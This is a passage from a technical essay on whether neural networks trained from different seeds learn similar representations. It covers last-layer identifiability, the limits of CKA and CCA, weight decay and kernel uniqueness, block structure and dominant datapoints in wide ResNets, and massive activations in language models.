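Now take M other labels and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L. If a second model, with f′ and L′, gives the same probabilities for every input, then

$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x) = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top f'(x).$$

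The two last layers match up to a linear map. CCA between them is 1, although CKA can be lower.

The proof requires L to be invertible, which is only possible with more labels than units in the last layer. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a width in the thousands at most, so it meets this requirement. A CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten labels, so the proof fails once the last layer has more than nine units. The last convolutional layer in the 2018 experiment had at least 128 filters. Most directions in a wide last layer don't affect the output of such a network, so activations along those directions can differ freely between seeds. If the set of labels is fixed, widening the last layer eventually removes the guarantee. Finding comparable guarantees for earlier layers is an open problem.

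### Nearly equal outputs

Real networks never have exactly equal outputs, and nearly equal outputs may guarantee very little similarity between representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves this with two models whose last layers have two units. In the first model, the output vectors g(y) point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, and the activations for each label form a cluster near that label's vector. The second model has the same arrangement with the labels in a different order. Both models pick the same label for every input, but the order can be chosen so that no linear map turns one model's activations into the other's.

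Lengthening the output vectors raises the probability that each model assigns to its most likely label. The two models' probabilities become almost identical, but their activations don't change. As the length rises from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models falls from 0.887 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation never exceeds 0.001. The divergence weights each difference in log probability by the probability of the label, so differences on unlikely labels add little to it. Two models can therefore both have almost zero training loss and still have unrelated last layers. Fehlauer and colleagues used the same divergence to show that larger Pythia models converge in their predictions, which doesn't guarantee that their representations are similar.

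The same paper looks for this reordering in ten ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-unit last layers. Cars and trucks were neighbours in every run, as were cats and dogs, but other classes changed places. In one run trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. These two networks had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean CCA correlation of only 0.55. The divergence between their predictions was considerable, about 1.1, so the example shows only that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations. Two units also crowd the ten classes together, leaving each with few possible neighbours. A wider layer could place all ten at equal distances from one another, so their order might matter much less.

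To get a guarantee, the paper defines a distance that gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. Its main term is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi_p(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi_{p'}(y)}\right]},$$

where ψ is the standard deviation, over inputs, of the log probability of y minus that of y₀. The full distance is the largest of several terms of this kind. It stays at about 1.32 for the two constructed models, however long their output vectors are.

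If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε. Dissimilarity here is one minus the average covariance along the best-matched pairs of directions, after standardizing each coordinate. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for M = 2 units and about 0.001 for M = 512. The two CIFAR-10 networks above were 1.55 apart, so the bound is uninformative for them.

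The theorem also provides limited information about hidden layers. It measures dissimilarity after multiplying the activations by Lᵀ, and the equation for the log probabilities shows that the outputs alone determine this product.

### Testing width with a two-unit representation

The paper's width experiment uses networks with three fully connected layers, each 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units wide, followed by a two-unit representation. The inputs are points in a plane. Each label covers one slice of a circle and the slice directly opposite, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 labels. The experiment trains networks from twenty random seeds for every combination of width and number of labels.

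As the networks widened, the mean distance between their output distributions fell, and so did the spread of those distances. Their representations also became more similar. The compared representations had two dimensions at every width, so the bias that extra dimensions introduce into CCA and CKA can't explain the trend.

The comparison left out networks with 90 percent accuracy or less, and most of these were narrow:

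| Labels | Width 16 | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| 10 | fewer than 5 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| 18 | fewer than 5 | fewer than 5 | 10 | 12 | 19 |

The table gives the number of networks that remained out of 20. The excluded networks would probably have been less alike than the rest, so leaving them out should make the trend look weaker. The four-label task gives the cleanest comparison, since only one of its 100 networks was excluded. Even there, wider networks may have been more accurate, since a cutoff of 90 percent doesn't hold accuracy fixed. The experiment is good evidence that width makes networks more similar near the output, but it doesn't show whether their wide hidden layers are also more similar, because it didn't compare those layers.

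### What could select one kernel?

Regularization that penalizes squared weights could remove much of the freedom that width creates. The earlier ReLU unit that computes σ(x₁) has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, so its squared weights sum to 2. Duplicating the unit and halving both outgoing weights raises the sum to 2.5. Setting all four weights to 1/√2 instead brings the sum back to 2, the lowest possible value. Each copy then contributes half as much to the kernel as the original unit, so the kernel is unchanged. A unit with no effect on the output has the smallest penalty when all its weights are zero, and it then contributes nothing to the kernel.

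Theiss and colleagues proved a general version of this. Group the units by where they bend the function, and suppose for simplicity that all the units in a group respond on the same side of the bend. Among networks related by the operations above, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have the kernel

$$K = \sum_q \lVert \beta_q \rVert\, f_q f_q^\top, \qquad \beta_q = \sum_{j \in q} \lVert w_j \rVert\, a_j ,$$

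where f is the group's response when its incoming weights have length 1, w is a unit's incoming weights including its constant, and a is its outgoing weights. Each feature counts in the kernel according to how much it contributes to the function. Units can also respond on opposite sides of a bend, and a further condition is then needed to make the kernel unique. When the conditions hold, the kernel is the same at every width that is large enough.

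Weight decay penalizes this sum, so it should push networks that compute the same function towards the same kernel. This prediction is about the minimum, and training may stop well before reaching it. The prediction also requires networks trained from different seeds to learn the same function.

Braun and colleagues asked which practical advantages would favour a particular kernel in linear networks. Better accuracy on new data and robustness to input noise do not, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁. Better generalization therefore can't by itself explain why representations agree in these networks.

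Robustness to noise in the weights does favour a particular kernel. An error in the output weights has a larger effect when the hidden activations are large, and an error in the incoming weights has a larger effect when the output weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss depends on

$$\lVert W_1 X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the columns of X are the training inputs. All the solutions that minimize this sum have the same kernel.

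Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks trained on MNIST from eight random starts. Adding, duplicating or rescaling units left the test error unchanged, but when the weights were noisy, the altered networks got worse faster than the originals. Duplication did less damage than the other changes because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Braun and colleagues suggest that training may favour solutions that are robust to noise, through explicit penalties or a built-in tendency of gradient descent, but they did not study how training would reach these solutions.

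Different selection rules can also lead to different kernels. In linear networks, minimizing the squared weights and minimizing sensitivity to weight noise give the same kernel when the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but generally not otherwise. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore have different kernels if their training favoured different rules, even if each rule determines a unique kernel.

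## Why do some very wide networks disagree across seeds?

Some wide networks trained in the ordinary way learn very different kernels from different seeds. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* describes the best-known case, image classifiers that are large relative to their training data. In these networks, one direction of activity outweighs all the others across many successive layers, and that direction differs from seed to seed.

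The networks were ResNets with three stages, which have 16, 32 and 64 channels in the standard version. A width multiplier scales all three, so a multiplier of 10 gives 160, 320 and 640 channels. One series used multipliers from 1 to 10 at depths of 14 to 38 layers, and the other varied the depth from 32 to 164 layers with the multiplier kept at 1. Each design was trained from ten seeds for 300 epochs, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The comparisons used linear CKA with the debiased estimator, so chance agreement can't have raised the scores.

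As the networks became wider or deeper, they developed a block structure, a long run of consecutive layers, mostly in the last two stages, with almost identical representations. The layers in a block share their first principal component, which explains most of their variance. Removing that component from every layer nearly eliminated the block. In smaller networks, where the first component explains little of the variance, removing it had almost no effect.

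A network's size relative to its training set matters more than its size alone. With less training data, blocks appeared in narrower and shallower networks. On CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, networks of standard width had to be deeper before a block appeared.

Comparisons between seeds gave opposite results for small and large networks:

| Network | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Block structure | CKA between seeds |
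|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, 1× | 93.8% | no | much the same pattern as within one network |
| ResNet-38, 10× | 95.7% | yes | some similarity outside the block, very little inside |
| ResNet-164, 1× | 94.4% | yes | some similarity outside the block, very little inside |

The wide networks were more accurate than the small ones, but their representations were less similar across seeds. The paper shows the similarity comparisons as heatmaps, without numbers. In the 2018 width experiment, greater accuracy went with greater similarity, but these results show that this relationship doesn't hold for all wide networks.

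### How one direction can hide ten others

A small example shows how far a single direction can lower CKA. Suppose that two networks share ten directions exactly, each with variance 1. Each network also has one private direction with variance 20, uncorrelated with everything in the other network. In the formula that weights overlaps by variance, only the ten shared directions contribute to the numerator:

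$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{10 \times 1 \times 1}{10 \times 1^2 + 20^2} = \frac{10}{410} \approx 0.02 .$$

Without the private directions, CKA would be 1. Each network's private direction carries two-thirds of its variance but accounts for 98 percent of the denominator, because CKA squares the variances. Even a much weaker private direction, with a variance of 3.2 (24 percent of the total), would reduce CKA to about 0.5.

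CCA gives the same two networks a mean of 10/11, or 0.91, and PWCCA gives 0.69 if each direction is a single unit.

The example suggests testing the wide ResNets by removing the first component from both networks and comparing what is left. However, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* shows the effect of removing it only within single networks, so we can't tell from the low CKA between seeds whether the rest of the block is similar across seeds.

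### Which images produce the dominant direction?

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) looked for the source of the dominant component by measuring how far each test image lies along it. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These images, which they call dominant datapoints, looked alike and were the same throughout the block.

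In one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, the dominant images all had blue backgrounds. In another, identical except for its seed, they had white backgrounds. Networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue, had dominant images with clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the role of colour with artificial images, each filled with the colour of a photograph's top left pixel. In the first network, solid blue produced even larger activations than the photographs had, while solid white produced much smaller ones. The pattern was reversed in the second network. Solid green had little effect in either network.

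They also left the most dominant images out of the comparison. Removing the top 10 percent eliminated the block in all three ResNet-164 runs they checked, and in one run removing 1 percent was enough. A small minority of images therefore determines what CKA measures in these layers.

This explains why the scores between seeds can be so close to zero. When one component explains nearly all the variance in both networks, CKA is roughly the squared correlation between the two components. Suppose that a share p of the images is dominant in each network, that the two groups don't overlap, and that all dominant images have the same large value while the rest have zero. The correlation is then −p/(1 − p), so

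$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 .$$

In one batch of 128 images, 14 were dominant for a ResNet-38 at ten times the standard width. If p is 14/128, CKA would be about 0.015, even though each network is responding to a real feature of the photographs.

The block forms long before its dominant images stop changing. In a ResNet-110, the first component explained most of the variance by about step 30, and the outline of the block changed little after epoch 20. The dominant images kept changing for much longer, so in the first half of training the block had little in common with its final state. Nguyen and colleagues infer that both the initial weights and the order of the training images help determine the result. Their seeds changed both, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

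*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) offers a possible explanation for the role of background colour, although it does not cover block structure. Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tracked the images whose loss changed most at each step. These images often came in opposing groups that shared one strong feature, such as a blue sky behind planes in one group and behind other objects in the other.

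An untrained network has no features that separate birds from planes, but it already responds strongly to a large patch of blue. Since sky makes "plane" more likely, using this response is the quickest way to reduce the loss, so gradient descent amplifies it. Later, once the network has better features, the response to sky can remain large because it still helps on some images and hurts on others. If several such features are available early in training, small differences between seeds could decide which one grows most.

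### Training choices that weaken it

The dominant component is not necessary for good accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss whenever the first component of a layer explained more than 20 percent of its variance:

$$\alpha \, \max\!\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i} - 0.2,\; 0\right),$$

where λ₁ is the variance along the first component and α sets the strength of the penalty. The blocks disappeared and accuracy did not fall.

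| Network | Training data | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, 1× | 6% of CIFAR-10 | 77.8 ± 0.4 | 79.2 ± 0.2 |
| ResNet-38, 10× | 6% of CIFAR-10 | 80.3 ± 0.4 | 81.4 ± 0.4 |
| ResNet-38, 10× | CIFAR-10 | 95.7 ± 0.2 | 95.9 ± 0.1 |
| ResNet-38, 10× | CIFAR-100 | 80.5 ± 0.2 | 81.1 ± 0.2 |

The first row also shows that a network needs little width to develop a block when data is scarce. With about 3,000 training images, even a 56-layer network of standard width had one.

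Other changes to training had similar effects. Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly mixes parallel branches of the network, eliminated the block at every size tested. Random changes to the colours of the training images reduced it, as we would expect if background colour is the cause. Starting from a pretrained network and cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 also reduced it, though some blocks remained in the largest networks.

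Networks trained with the variance penalty, Shake-Shake or pretraining were also more similar across seeds. The pretraining result is the hardest to interpret, because networks that start from the same pretrained weights would resemble each other anyway. The penalty result is the most informative, because the penalty changes neither the starting point nor the data.

In the earlier example, reducing the private direction's variance from 20 to 2.5, or 20 percent of the total, raises CKA from 0.02 to 0.62 with no change in the ten shared directions. The penalty should have a similar effect if the networks already share their other directions. If those directions were unrelated, shrinking the first one would not produce agreement, so the rise in similarity under the penalty is evidence that networks trained with it share much of the rest. It is weaker evidence about ordinary wide networks, because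 the penalty may also change which other features they learn, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that such interventions can have side effects.

### Why did wide networks agree in 2019?

These results seem to contradict the 2019 finding that CKA between seeds approaches 1 as layers widen. Both experiments used CIFAR-10 for training and linear CKA to measure similarity, so the difference must come from the networks or how they were trained.

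The networks certainly differed in their dominant components. Kornblith and colleagues found that in the 2019 networks, the components with the most variance were similar across seeds. A large component raises CKA if both networks share it, and lowers CKA just as effectively if it is specific to one network.

The ResNets had skip connections, which add the input of a group of layers to the group's output, and the 2019 networks did not. This difference probably doesn't explain the blocks, because *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* also tested ResNets with these connections removed, and blocks still emerged as the networks widened.

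The total number of weights doesn't explain the difference either. A ResNet-110 of standard width has about 1.7 million weights and shows a block, while a ResNet-38 at twice the width has about 2.2 million and shows none. A network from the 2019 width experiment would have 2.2 million weights at about 200 channels per layer.

Depth is a more likely explanation. The 2019 width experiment used networks with eight convolutional layers, while the wide ResNet with low agreement had 38 layers. In a separate experiment, Kornblith and colleagues made similar plain networks deeper by repeating their layers. Accuracy fell from 93.9 percent at ten layers to 91.3 percent at 66, where more than half of the layers had become very similar to the last one. That looks a lot like a block, though they did not compare these networks across seeds. Width may therefore increase agreement between seeds in shallow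 networks but produce a dominant direction that differs between seeds in deeper ones. Training networks of 8, 20 and 38 layers over the same range of widths would test this.

Regularization could also contribute. Nguyen and colleagues used a weight decay of either 0.001 or 0.005, but did not report how it affects agreement between seeds. The earlier theorem that weight decay favours a single kernel covers only networks with one hidden layer, and batch normalization weakens the reasoning behind the theorem because it lets a layer have large activations without large weights. The ResNets were also trained on the same data 300 times, and networks of different widths lose their consistency when data is repeated. None of the block-structure experiments used μP or trained on each image only once, so they don't contradict the evidence for agreement under those conditions.

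### Dominant directions in transformers

Large language models also have dominant directions, because a few channels carry massive activations, which are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds them in fixed channels, at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They appear in the early layers and persist through the middle ones, much as a block's dominant direction persists across its layers.

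Very large activations also dominate the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in language models with such activations in their middle layers, one or two components explain 50 to 90 percent of the variance in those layers. In models without them, such as Llama-3-8B, it takes hundreds of components to explain as much.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared the channels across seeds. They looked at the sink token, usually the first in the text, which receives the attention that has no useful place to go. In three runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the three largest channels at this token were entirely different:

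| Seed | Three largest channels |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The model has 1,024 channels, so three random sets of three channels would have no overlap about 97 percent of the time. None of these runs is among the two that van der Wal and colleagues flagged for unusual training. Two smaller models with 512 channels shared one of their top three channels, which would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time.

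Two seeds can have their large activations in differently numbered channels and still have the same kernel, because reordering the channels doesn't change it. The kernels differ when different inputs produce the large activations, as in the ResNets, where these were blue images for one seed and white images for another. In language models, the same tokens often produce them for every seed, and the dominant direction then raises CKA, as the shared strong unit did for networks D and E. In the example with ten shared directions, making the strong direction shared and the other ten private would give a CKA of 400/410, or about 0.98. A high CKA between language models may therefore reflect little more than their response to the first token, so a careful comparison would report the score with and without that token. McClendon and colleagues found that the sink token can also differ between seeds,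 which could make the score very low. They did not compare kernels, so the size of either effect is unknown.

The problem probably gets worse with longer training. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the share of the sink token's squared activation carried by the three largest channels rose from 0.55 to 0.99. Weight decay matters too. In a 51-million-parameter model, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient. If nothing else changed, quartering the coefficient would double the activation and quadruple its variance. Two training recipes could then give different CKA scores even if the networks agreed equally well on everything else.

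Language models also seem to need massive activations more than a ResNet needs its dominant component. In the 410-million-parameter model, removing any one of the leading channels reduced attention to the sink token by at most 0.015, while removing the top three together reduced it by 0.08. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their answer, and the outlier formed again inside it. Language models from different seeds may therefore need a dominant direction for the same purpose, even though the seed determines which channels carry it.

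### What block structure implies for universality

Universality is the claim that independently trained networks learn the same features. If this means that whole representations converge as networks widen, the wide ResNets are a clear counterexample. They are accurate and trained in a standard way, yet their kernels have very little in common inside the block. The disagreement is not just noise, because the dominant component tracks a real property of the photographs.

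A weaker version of the claim is that networks share the features that matter for the task and differ in a component that adds little. There is decent evidence for the second part. Penalizing the component did not reduce accuracy. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* also trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations, and their accuracy barely improved from the start of a block to its end. Deleting parts of the middle stage, where there was a block, had little effect on accuracy. These last two results are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because a layer that only passes its input along is redundant even if that input is essential.

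The evidence that the remaining features are shared is weaker. It is mainly that representations outside the block are similar across seeds, and that networks trained with the variance penalty agree more with each other.

Even the dominant component may be less private than it seems. A network dominated by blue backgrounds could still represent white ones, only with less variance. Suppose that two networks share twelve directions. Ten have variance 1 in both, the eleventh has variance 20 in the first network and 1 in the second, and the twelfth has variance 1 in the first and 20 in the second. Then

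$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{10 + 20 + 20}{10 + 1 + 400} \approx 0.12 ,$$

although the two networks contain exactly the same features, and CCA is 1. In that case, the seed would determine how strongly the network represents each feature rather than which features it learns.

Two measurements on wide ResNets of the kind already studied would help decide between these possibilities. The first is CKA between seeds after removing each network's dominant component, which would test whether the remaining features agree. The second is how well one network's dominant component can be predicted from all of the other network's activations on held-out images. If the prediction is accurate, the networks share even the feature that makes them look so different.
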